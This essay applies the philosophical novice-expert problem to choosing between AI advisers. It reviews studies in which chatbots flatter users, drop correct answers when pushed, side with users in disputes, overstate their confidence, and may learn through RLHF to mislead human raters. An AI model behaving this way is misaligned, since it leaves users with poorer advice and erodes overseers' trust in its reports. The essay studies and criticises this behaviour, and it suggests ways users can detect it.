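# The Novice–Expert Problem in Choosing Which AI Adviser to Trust

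## The problem of choosing between experts, and how AI advisers change it

The novice–expert problem is a question in social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people get knowledge from one another. A novice cannot judge from her own knowledge whether an answer in a given field is right. If two supposed experts give her incompatible answers, can she have good grounds for trusting one more than the other, and what would those grounds be? Philosophers first asked this about doctors, scientists and expert witnesses. The question now arises for AI advisers, which are AI systems that people consult for an answer or a recommendation. They are usually chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text how to produce more of it.

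The problem is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. In the 1980s the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily "blind", though he did not deny that laypeople can gain knowledge from experts. Blind trust sounds like trust without reasons. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, examined whether laypeople are really in that position, and the article gave the problem its modern form.

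### The novice's position

Goldman asks whether novices can make justified judgments about rival experts "while remaining novices". The condition matters because a novice with enough time could study the subject and stop being one. Goldman assumes that time, cost or ability prevents novices from doing this before they must decide. He also sets aside cases where one expert assesses another, such as a physicist testing a colleague's claims against her own views about physics. A novice has no views on the subject, or none that she trusts enough to use as a test.

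Suppose a tenant's heating fails in January and her landlord is slow to repair it. She asks two AI systems whether she may withhold the rent until he does. The first answer is yes, provided she gives him written notice, but the second is no, because she would fall into arrears and he could start to evict her. The law differs from place to place, she is not a lawyer, and the rent is due on Friday.

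Goldman mentions two philosophers, Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, who defend versions of the principle that a hearer may accept what she is told unless she has reason not to. Such principles don't help the tenant choose between conflicting answers. She may have some initial right to believe either one, but she cannot believe both, so she has to choose based on what she can find out about the two sources.

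One of Goldman's examples shows that such findings can matter. A man sits in a parked car with his eyes closed and hears someone nearby describe the make and colour of each passing vehicle. He has no reason to doubt the descriptions. Then he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. He no longer has a reason to believe the descriptions, although he has learned nothing about the cars.

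Goldman explains why the tenant cannot simply read the two answers and see which argument is better by distinguishing esoteric from exoteric statements. Esoteric statements belong to the field of expertise, and the novice cannot check whether they are true, as she can with exoteric ones. "Your agreement makes the landlord responsible for the heating" is exoteric for the tenant, because she can read the agreement. "The courts here treat a heating failure as grounds for withholding rent" is esoteric, because she cannot tell whether it is true even though she understands every word. Other esoteric statements use technical terms she does not even understand. An expert's argument usually relies on many esoteric premises, and the novice is also badly placed to judge how strongly they support the conclusion.

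A statement can move from one kind to the other over time. Goldman's example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, which is esoteric for an ordinary person in 2000 but exoteric for anyone in Santa Fe on the day. The tenant's question could change in the same way if a court ruled on her case, though by then she would have acted on one answer or the other.

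Goldman replies to Hardwig that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons can still have her own reasons for trusting the expert, so her trust need not be blind. A housing lawyer's reasons for a conclusion, R, would include statutes, past cases and a sense of how local judges read them. The tenant has little or none of this, but she might have different reasons, which Goldman labels R\*, for thinking that this lawyer has good reasons, or better ones than a rival. Goldman claims only that being a novice does not rule out having R\*, not that novices always have it or come by it easily.

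### Five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five places where a novice might look for such reasons, without claiming that the list is complete. Each has a counterpart in the tenant's case.

1. The arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals' views. The tenant has two conversations on her screen and can prolong both.
2. Agreement from other supposed experts. She can put the question to a third system.
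3. Appraisals by "meta-experts", meaning third parties who assess the experts, along with the formal credentials that such appraisals produce. For AI systems these include rankings, test scores and certificates.
4. Evidence of the experts' interests and biases. Companies with something to sell built both of her systems.
5. The experts' track records. Somebody may have compared the two systems' earlier answers on housing law with what the courts decided.

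Suppose she finds something under one of these headings. How far should it move her? Goldman takes a tool from probability theory, the likelihood ratio, which he uses to analyse agreement among experts. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. The tool works equally well for any sign, that is, any observable feature that a novice treats as evidence of reliability. The rule for using it is short:

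odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The tenant begins with no preference, so the odds that the first system is right are 1 to 1. Its answer cites a numbered section of a housing statute. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 percent of right answers to questions like hers contain such a citation and 40 percent of wrong answers do. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 40, or 2, so the odds become 2 to 1 and the probability that the first system is right rises from 50 percent to about 67 percent. If 80 percent of wrong answers also contained such a citation, the ratio would be 1, and she should stay at 50 percent even though the citation looks just as impressive.

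She cannot tell what the second figure is, how often wrong answers include a citation, because she would first have to know which answers were wrong. She can therefore see a sign such as a citation without knowing how strong it is as evidence. Philosophers disagree about how often laypeople can overcome this problem.

### Whether an AI system can stand in the expert's place

The philosopher Rico Hauswald calls the AI version of the puzzle the "subject/2-AI" problem, as Bell (2026) reports in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*. It asks how a layperson should choose among competing AI systems in a field she does not know. The problem clearly parallels Goldman's, but Goldman defined experts with people in mind. His experts hold a large stock of true beliefs and can apply it to new questions. Most accounts of testimony also require that the speaker intend to communicate something. Bell's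 working assumption is that present AI systems probably have neither beliefs nor intentions. If so, they are not experts in Goldman's sense and do not, strictly speaking, testify, and one might wonder whether the tenant's question makes sense.

One possible solution is to redefine epistemic authority. Hauswald proposes that it is, roughly, anything that indicates the truth of a claim strongly enough that a person should believe it. Bell objects that this definition is too broad, because tree rings reliably indicate a tree's age, yet nobody would call them an authority. He adds that a new definition would not help anyone decide which of two systems to trust.

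Bell's alternative is to keep the definitions as they are and use the human expert as a model, somewhat as a scientist uses a model of a physical system. The first step is to find features that the human expert and the AI system share. The second is to ask whether those features are what makes the human worth relying on. The third is to check that no difference between the two stops those features from making the AI system worth relying on too. Bell thinks the method works well for choosing between rivals. Consensus, track record and bias matter with human experts because they bear on whether a source is likely to be right, and a source can be likely to be right without having beliefs.

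This seems correct for track records, where only the answers count, but less clearly so for bias. Bell lists AI features that have no human counterpart, including the lapses and biases of the people who built the system, and judges that none of them affects the comparison. Yet a builder's bias could make one system worse than another. The tenant therefore also has to consider the company that built the system, which complicates the model but does not refute it.

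Others deny that AI systems are experts. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems lack the intellectual abilities and the relation to understanding that expertise requires. They argue instead that a person who uses an AI system successfully can form a hybrid with it that is both an expert and an authority. A radiologist with a good diagnostic program might be such a pair. This idea is less helpful to the tenant, because she does not know which system to pair with.

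Grundmann, in *Experts*, thinks that experts don't need understanding. His example is the Indian mathematician Ramanujan, who found correct solutions to hard problems without having proofs. Grundmann holds that Ramanujan was still an expert and that lay mathematicians should have deferred to him. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, goes further, arguing that some AI systems already serve as authorities because they are reliable and better placed than their users. He considers it a weakness in a theory to require that authorities have beliefs. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, hold that the comparison with experts was meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that AI is an expert.

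The tenant can leave most of this dispute open. They need to know only whether an adviser is worth believing, and an adviser can be worth believing without being an expert. In another of Grundmann's cases, Max knows no advanced mathematics, but his close friend is a world-famous mathematician who answers any question he passes on. Grundmann says Max is not an expert, since he only repeats what he hears. A novice with a mathematical question would still do well to ask him.

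The tenant also needs to judge how reliable her advisers are before any theory of deference can guide her. Lange writes about how much weight to give an authority, and treats how to recognise one as a separate question. On his account, a user should withhold or revisit her deference when a comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees. This applies to the tenant only if her two systems are comparably reliable, which is what she is trying to find out.

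### What differs from the human case

Four differences between AI advisers and human experts bear on the evidence a novice can gather.

A novice can question AI advisers more easily than human experts. Goldman's novice often meets the experts' arguments only second-hand, in a newspaper account that leaves out the details, and a lawyer who would supply them charges for the time. The tenant can ask both systems for their reasons, ask again in simpler words, and paste one system's answer into the other conversation, at any hour and for little or no money. But questioning a chatbot is not quite like questioning a person. Magnus points out in *On trusting chatbots* that a chatbot's output depends on the wording of the question and on everything earlier in the conversation. Her fifth question may draw out more of the grounds for the first answer, or it may produce a different answer because of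 how she worded it.

AI advisers also change quickly. A solicitor with twenty years of experience is much the same adviser she was last spring, but companies replace their models within months. Magnus notes that engineers may also alter a system between major updates, which makes chatbots "moving targets". When a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, an outsider cannot tell whether it has improved in general or the company has fixed only that case. In the calculation above, the share of wrong answers that contain a citation may be 40 percent for one version and 80 percent for the next, so a novice who had learned the first figure could not rely on it for the new version.

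The makers of rival AI systems train them on overlapping collections of text, with similar methods. Magnus concludes that consulting several chatbots is little better than consulting one. He was writing in 2023 and 2024 and argued from the general nature of the technology, without measuring how often systems make the same errors, so "little better" is a conjecture. Human experts are not independent of one another either. Goldman notes that people in the same field are very commonly subject to the same influences, and he shows that agreement between sources adds nothing when one merely repeats the other. The common influences may be greater among AI advisers. The tenant's two systems disagree, so what they share has not led them to the same answer. Shared influences become a more serious problem if she asks a third system and it gives the same answer as one of the first two, because that agreement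 may add little evidence.

The last difference is breadth. Human expertise is always limited to a domain, and Grundmann treats it as uncontroversial that nobody can be an expert on everything. This limit helps a novice judge advice. A dentist asked about rent will probably suggest a lawyer, and if the dentist answers anyway, the patient knows to discount the answer. The tenant's chatbot will discuss her rent, boiler, cough and tax return in the same manner, and it has no job title from which she could infer where its competence stops.

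A novice also can't safely use an AI adviser's answers on topics she knows to judge its reliability on topics she doesn't. Magnus argues that an ordinary source is unlikely to be reliable only on the topics a reader already knows, so good answers on those topics give her some reason to trust it on related ones. But he found that ChatGPT 3.5 could give a pretty good account of a well-known argument in the philosophy of science and then, in the same conversation, a plainly wrong account of a closely related but obscure thesis. Newer systems make fewer such mistakes, and Magnus's low estimate of chatbots in general is now badly out of date. Still, a tenant who knows a lot about boilers and finds a system's answers about them excellent doesn't know how good its answers about rent are.

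## Fluency and confidence as signs of a good adviser

Both answers on the tenant's screen appeared within seconds and read well, with tidy paragraphs and no hesitation. A lawyer who talked to her like that would probably have impressed her, and with some reason. Goldman imagines a novice watching two experts argue. He suggests that if one of them replies quickly and smoothly, she may have met her rival's points before and thought out her replies. People usually get that kind of ease from long practice, so it is some evidence of practice.

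A fluent, confident manner is weak evidence of expertise. Goldman calls quickness and smoothness "problematic indicators", because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. In a note, he reports the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it. The sophists of ancient Greece, who taught persuasive speaking for a fee, worked in one such market. Courts in which each side hires its own experts are another, since a litigant will pay more for a witness whom jurors believe. A juror therefore learns less from a hired witness's assured manner than from the same manner in a stranger she met by chance.

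A chatbot's fluency depends even less on practice in the subject. The model produces a wrong paragraph about housing law by the same process as a right one, just as quickly and grammatically. The company that makes the model also gains when people find it convincing.

### When a sign carries information

A sign helps a novice only if good advisers show it more often than bad ones or, for a single adviser, if right answers show it more often than wrong ones. A sign that accompanies most right answers may accompany wrong ones almost as often. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system is right 80 percent of the time and sounds confident in 90 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 80, or 1.125. A confident tone therefore raises the odds that an answer is right from 4 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, which increases the probability from 80 percent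 to about 82 percent.

She would learn more from a hesitant answer, because when nearly every answer has a sign, its absence can be more informative than its presence. Only 10 percent of the right answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones lack the confident tone, so hesitation halves the odds that an answer is right to 2 to 1, a probability of 67 percent.

Suppose another system is also right 80 percent of the time and also sounds confident in 90 percent of its right answers, but in only 30 percent of its wrong ones. The ratio for a confident tone is then 3. Its confident answers are right about 92 percent of the time, and its hesitant ones only 36 percent. The two systems are equally accurate, but this one is more useful because its tone helps her tell which answers to rely on and which to check. It is better calibrated, meaning that how confident it sounds more closely matches how often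 it is right. A novice who simply preferred the adviser that sounds confident more often would pick the other system.

### How training can spread polish to wrong answers

Language models learn to write fluently from their training text, and they do so whether or not what they write is true. A later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), may add to the problem. People rate a model's answers, and the developers train another program, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the original model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

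Training on raters' preferences should make answers more accurate when the raters can tell right from wrong. If they can't, or are in a hurry, they may favour answers that sound confident or are long, and the training will then make both right and wrong answers longer and more confident. In the calculation above, both percentages rise towards 100 and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1. The same training can also encourage sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate.

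In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared how people judged a model's output before and after RLHF. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After RLHF, they approved more of the output, although it was hardly more often correct. The share of wrong output that they accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and by 18.3 for the programs.

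These numbers are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found major bugs that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They do not dispute that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead the humans, so the mechanism is still plausible, but the 24 percent is not a reliable estimate of its size.

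### Explanations and displayed reasoning

An explanation might seem a better sign of a good adviser than tone, since it gives the reader something to assess. Two experiments tested this with people who mostly could not work out the answers themselves.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight hard two-choice factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers used real chatbots to prepare answers, half of them wrong, and presented them as coming from an imaginary system called Theta. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

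Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high school graduates to judge a model's answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Again, half the answers were wrong. The participants were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw the answers in a different form. The first group saw only the answers. The second saw the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that some models generate before they answer, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The last two groups saw explanations written after the answer, which for one group only supported the answer and for the other gave reasons both for and against it.

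Current systems are far more than 50 percent accurate, but the figure suits the tenant's situation. When two advisers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so at most half of the answers she gets are right.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions: answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Factual questions: with explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
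| Factual questions: with sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Factual questions: with both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |
| Exam problems: answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | +6.2 |
| Exam problems: with reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | +21.0 |
| Exam problems: with summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | +15.0 |
| Exam problems: with argument in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | +16.0 |
| Exam problems: with arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | +20.8 |

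Without explanations, people accepted Theta's wrong answers to the factual questions more often than its right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. The explanations raised acceptance of both, which is why the researchers warn that they encourage overreliance. But they raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by less than 5, so they did more than make every answer more persuasive.

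Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only seeing the arguments for and against an answer improved people's judgment. But in their data, people who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and no more wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw both sides did. People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, which matters most to someone who could lose her home by following bad advice. However, each percentage rests on about 100 judgments, and the seven-point drop from the answer-alone group is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

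People judged answers more accurately when they found the reasoning trace unhelpful, which fits the earlier calculation about hesitant answers. When they rated a trace as helpful, they accepted the answer 87 percent of the time, and only 56 percent of their verdicts were correct. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36 percent of the time, and 67 percent of their verdicts were correct, because most of the answers that followed such traces were wrong.

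This works only for flaws the reader notices. According to *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who spotted an error in a model's displayed reasoning trusted it much less, while those who missed the error trusted it nearly as much as flawless reasoning. The tenant would notice if an answer confused her with her landlord, but probably not if it misread a statute.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) raise a more general worry about displayed reasoning in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*. They argue that step-by-step text invites readers to treat a system as a thinker, because it resembles a person working through a problem. Readers who also believe that AI is cleverer than they are may then hand their judgment over to it. Yet the text may not describe the process that produced the answer. Lack and colleagues would actively discourage people from asking models for their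 reasons, but they report no experiment, and the exam results don't support going that far. Step-by-step text can help someone judge an answer even if it is a poor record of how the model reached it.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used two AI models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of non-expert readers. It collected 2,730 of their judgments about forecasts of a household's electricity use, some accompanied by a well-written explanation. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks, and the presence of text, whatever its content, raised the models' confidence. The result is reason for caution about using one AI model to assess another's explanations, but because the study tested no people, it is at most a hint about how they would respond.

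### Length and warmth

People trust longer answers more, even though length doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right, using only the text that came with it. In one experiment, with 179 participants, they varied the length of that text. Each participant saw some answers with a statement of about nine words, such as one giving the answer and the model's confidence, some with a short explanation, and some with a long explanation of roughly 60 to 115 words. Participants were more confident in answers that came with longer text.

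Long explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 50 percent. People scored 54 percent with the long explanations and 57 percent with the bare statements, a difference too small to treat as real.

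Friendliness seems to work in a similar way. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six questions with help from either a neutral chatbot or a warm one. The warm version used emojis, praised each question and offered to keep talking, but gave the same information. Both versions were wrong half the time. Warmth roughly doubled the estimated odds that a person would agree with a wrong answer. It raised the odds of agreeing with a right answer by nearly as much, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. A sign that moves people equally towards right and wrong answers raises trust without helping them tell the two apart. The evidence is modest, since warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right.

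### Signs that help

Contradictions are useful to a novice because she can often see that two statements clash without knowing which of them is false. In the experiment with Theta, the wrong answer about Brazil included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but it also gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which puts the share at just under half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. People accepted 70 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83 percent of those with consistent ones.

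That is an improvement, but most people still accepted an answer that contradicted itself. The absence of a contradiction is also weak evidence that an answer is right, since nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were consistent. Kim and colleagues asked a chatbot to argue for each wrong answer, so the rates in ordinary use may differ.

Links to sources helped more than explanations did in the same experiment. On their own, links lowered acceptance of wrong answers by ten points and raised acceptance of right ones by six. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but didn't open any. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The links were also all genuine, and most led to accurate pages.

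Some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. An unopened link, like a confident tone, can accompany a wrong answer. If the tenant opens hers, she can check whether the section of the housing statute exists and mentions withholding rent, but she still won't know how local courts interpret it.

Whether people check a chatbot's answer seems to depend more on who they are than on what they are reading. Yazan and colleagues tracked the web pages their participants visited and found that 82 of the 199 consulted sources other than AI for all six questions, while 63 did so for none. People who already trusted chatbots checked less. Neither the correctness of the answer nor the chatbot's warmth made a significant difference to checking.

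Making evidence easier to inspect may not change this much. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a small experiment with a tool that set a model's claims about research papers beside the evidence for them. With the tool, people reported less trust in the model but relied on its output about as much as before. The researchers suggest that participants may have been too busy learning the tool to edit their work.

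Stated uncertainty could be the most useful sign if it were accurate. The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers contain some information about its reliability, but users don't normally see them. Steyvers and colleagues used these probabilities to separate right answers from wrong ones, and scored 75 to 78 percent on the measure described above. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 59 or 60 percent, so the explanations left out much of the information in the probabilities.

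The researchers then produced explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When they selected only explanations whose phrase matched the model's internal probability, people judged the answers' reliability better. People did not answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately, presumably because recognising a doubtful answer did not give them a better one. The tenant has a rival answer, so a reliable warning might help her more.

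Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked five models new reasoning questions and had them state in words the percentage chance that their answers were right. These figures were too high by between 20 and 60 percent, depending on the model. People who took the same kind of test expected to be right 70 percent of the time and were right 66 percent of the time.

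The models were right more often when they stated higher confidence, but their stated confidence did not match their accuracy. For GPT-4o and o1, two of the more accurate models, accuracy fell by about 25 points for every ten-point drop in stated confidence. When these two models stated 100 percent confidence, they were right roughly 80 to 86 percent of the time. On that pattern, a stated confidence of 90 percent would mean an accuracy of only 55 to 60 percent.

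Readers did not make the correction. In a follow-up experiment, Sun and colleagues let people revise their own answers after seeing a model's. This made them more accurate by about six or seven percentage points, but their confidence rose more, so their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points. When they also saw the model's stated confidence, their overconfidence grew by 7.6 points, with no significant further gain in accuracy.

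All five models are now old, and newer ones may be better calibrated, but the tenant cannot find that out from the conversation. If one of her systems gives an answer with a stated confidence of 90 percent, she needs data on how often that version's answers at that confidence level have been right.

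## Agreeableness and what users choose when they try several systems

The tenant wants to withhold rent until the heating works, and she has probably let both systems know. This could distort her comparison, because AI systems are prone to sycophancy. A sycophantic system may drop a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one, side with the user in a quarrel, or praise an essay more when the user says she wrote it.

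Agreement is normally a small point in an adviser's favour. Suppose the tenant is 70 percent sure that she may withhold the rent, and that opinions she holds with this much confidence are right 70 percent of the time. An adviser that ignores her opinion and is right 90 percent of the time would agree with her in 66 cases out of 100: 63 in which both are right and 3 in which both are wrong. One that also ignores her opinion but is right only 60 percent of the time would agree in 54. So she has some reason to prefer the adviser that agrees.

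The reasoning fails if the adviser's answer depends on the tenant's own opinion. A system that repeats her opinion agrees with her every time, even if it is unreliable on housing law. If one of her systems might do this, agreement is, if anything, a sign of the worse adviser. If she overlooks this, she uses her opinion as evidence that the system is good and then uses the system's answer as evidence for her opinion, so she becomes more confident without having learned anything.

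Most real systems fall between these extremes. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 models, with and without a user's opinion attached. Every model was most accurate when the opinion was right and least accurate when it was wrong. Accuracy fell most, from 57 percent to 28, when a wrong answer was presented as what "we" think. Larger models resisted wrong opinions better, so the leading commercial systems, which the study did not include, may do better still.

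Models also take the user's side on personal matters. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

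### What people preferred

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal situation with three chatbots, which they knew only as Models A, B and C. All three ran on GPT-4o, with one instructed to affirm the user's views, one to stay neutral and one to question them. After three exchanges with each, participants picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. The affirming chatbot was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance.

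People who chose the affirming chatbot were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They did not differ significantly from people who chose the others in how often they cited useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often mentioned objective advice. In another of the team's experiments, 391 people rated either the affirming or the neutral version. The affirming one scored higher for emotional support and for making people feel certain, but not significantly higher for information and practical advice.

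People may therefore be able to tell pleasant advice from informative advice, but this does not fully protect them. In a three-week experiment by the same team, people who talked to the affirming version found the conversations more helpful and had stronger intentions to act on the advice than people who talked to either of the other two versions.

Cheng and colleagues asked about trust directly in three experiments with 2,405 participants. People read a system's replies or chatted with one, and the system either affirmed their conduct in a conflict or did not. Those who got the affirming version rated its replies higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to return to it. The preprint, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), put the difference in rated quality at about 9 percent in the two experiments it covers. The affirming version also left people more convinced they were in the right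 and less willing to make amends, whether its wording was warm or machine-like.

Participants rated both versions as equally objective, according to Stanford's article on the research, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. They may have missed the flattery because the language was sober. For example, one user asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that this behaviour, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

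In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured accuracy and approval for four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed an "objective" version to put accuracy above agreement, another to be mildly sycophantic, and a third to be strongly sycophantic. The baseline version had no such instructions.

| Version | Accuracy on plain questions | Accuracy after a user repeatedly argued for another answer |
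|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 54% | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 8.7% |

The two columns come from different sets of questions, so the four versions can be compared only within a column. They performed equally well until a user pushed back, after which their performance differed widely.

Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of the versions. The objective version averaged 3.73 on a five-point trust scale, and the baseline averaged 4.26. The objective version also scored lower than all three others for respect and satisfaction. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of these measures. The baseline was already very agreeable. It sided with the user 72 to 80 percent of the time in three tests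 where a neutral system would do so half the time.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, also found that extra sycophancy did not make people like a chatbot more. About 1,500 participants made ten decisions each, such as how much to invest in a fund or how much tax somebody owed. They first said which way they were leaning, and before most of the decisions they talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. In the ordinary version, 62 percent of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the person's leaning, compared with 77 percent in a more sycophantic version. People found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that last difference could be chance.

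The four studies are compatible. Ibrahim, Cheng, Naveed and their colleagues all included versions that were less agreeable than an ordinary chatbot, and people liked those less. In the two studies where a chatbot was made more agreeable than usual, people didn't like it any more than the ordinary one. A company that wants its users to come back thus has little reason to make its chatbot much more or less agreeable than usual.

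Conlon and Schwardmann also found that sycophantic advice can still be useful. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about one standard deviation apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by about a fifth and reduced errors on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 percent had expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic version left the gap roughly unchanged.

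Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. The tenant could do the same if she knew how much each system favours its users. The researchers tested 102 other models and found that all of them favour their users, so she should discount what both of her systems tell her. She has no easy way to find out which one she should discount more.

### How much a preference reveals about reliability

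Ibrahim and colleagues asked people only which system they wanted to continue talking to, which is different from asking which one they judged reliable. Someone upset about a quarrel with a friend may reasonably choose the chatbot that seems to understand her, but the tenant needs a correct answer more than she needs company.

The results on trust are closer to her situation, but each participant who gave those ratings used only one version. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy on factual questions but trust in discussions of policy. Their study therefore does not show whether people would have trusted the less accurate answers more if they had seen both. Nor did it separate disagreement from tone, so the objective version may have been rated lower for being brusque.

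A bigger obstacle to applying these results is that three of the four studies compared versions of a single model. The versions treated users differently but could give them nearly the same information, so these three studies cannot show whether people notice when one system is better informed than another.

Conlon and Schwardmann also varied the model, using GPT-4o for some conversations and the newer GPT-5.2 for others. Participants did not know which model they had, but they rated GPT-5.2 as more useful by 0.18 points on a five-point scale and wanted to use it again about five percentage points more often. The difference in rated usefulness between the models was nearly three times the difference between the two levels of sycophancy. Users' preferences therefore probably reflect quality in part. The tenant's preference for one system may reflect how useful it is if her systems are about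 equally agreeable, but it is more likely to reflect the difference in bluntness if one is much blunter than the other.

### Hiding one's view

The tenant can make the comparison fairer by not telling the systems what she thinks. In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues turned each of 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics into statements of varying conviction. Three models showed almost no sycophancy in reply to the questions, but their sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher in reply to the statements. "I am convinced" drew more sycophancy than a plain assertion. Having a model turn a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. The UK AI Security Institute, where the researchers work, therefore advises users to ask "Is X true?" instead of saying they believe X. The topics had no clear right answers,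 so the study does not show that questions produce more accurate replies.

If the tenant keeps her opinion to herself, she can weigh it afterwards against an answer that does not depend on it. She may get the right answer less often this way, since the models that Seo and colleagues tested did best when the user supplied it, but she learns nothing new from a system that is right because she told it the answer.

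If she has already revealed her hopes, she should give more weight to a no than to a yes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system that has picked up her hopes says yes in 95 percent of cases where yes is right and in 60 percent of cases where yes is wrong. It then says no in 5 percent and 40 percent of those cases. A yes multiplies the odds that yes is right by only about 1.6, while a no multiplies the odds that yes is wrong by 8. If both of her systems behave like this, a no from the second should outweigh a yes from the first.

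Neutral wording does not always make models less agreeable. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, gave nine models the same personal situations in eight wordings. The models were often more affirming when asked for reassurance and tended to be less so when asked for an independent judgment. But when asked for open-ended advice, some models affirmed the user at a high rate in nearly every wording, including the neutral one. This may be because the user was still telling the story from her own side.

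For *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 60 disputes, such as ones between roommates or colleagues, and always included both parties' accounts in full. They changed only the order of the accounts and which one they labelled as the user's. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, leaned towards the user's side in all 60 disputes, and GPT-4.1 did so on average. Telling the models not to be sycophantic left Qwen heavily biased and made GPT-4.1 biased against the user.

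Putting the dispute to a fresh copy of the model, with the parties labelled as, for example, Person D and Person Q, worked better. The copy could not favour the user because nothing in the text identified her. When the original models received the copy's verdict, they usually adopted it, though more readily when it suited the user.

The tenant can do this herself by opening a new conversation, with memory of earlier ones switched off, and describing a landlord and a tenant without mentioning that she is one of them. Asking a system to forget what she has already told it is a poor substitute. In a related test, Christian and Mazor asked models to answer as if they did not know the race and gender of the people they were judging. This instruction moved the answers further from those of a copy that had not been given those details.

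### Reversing the question

She can also ask the question twice in separate conversations, once as the tenant and once as the landlord. If a system assures the tenant that she may withhold the rent and the landlord that the tenant may not, she can see the contradiction without knowing any law.

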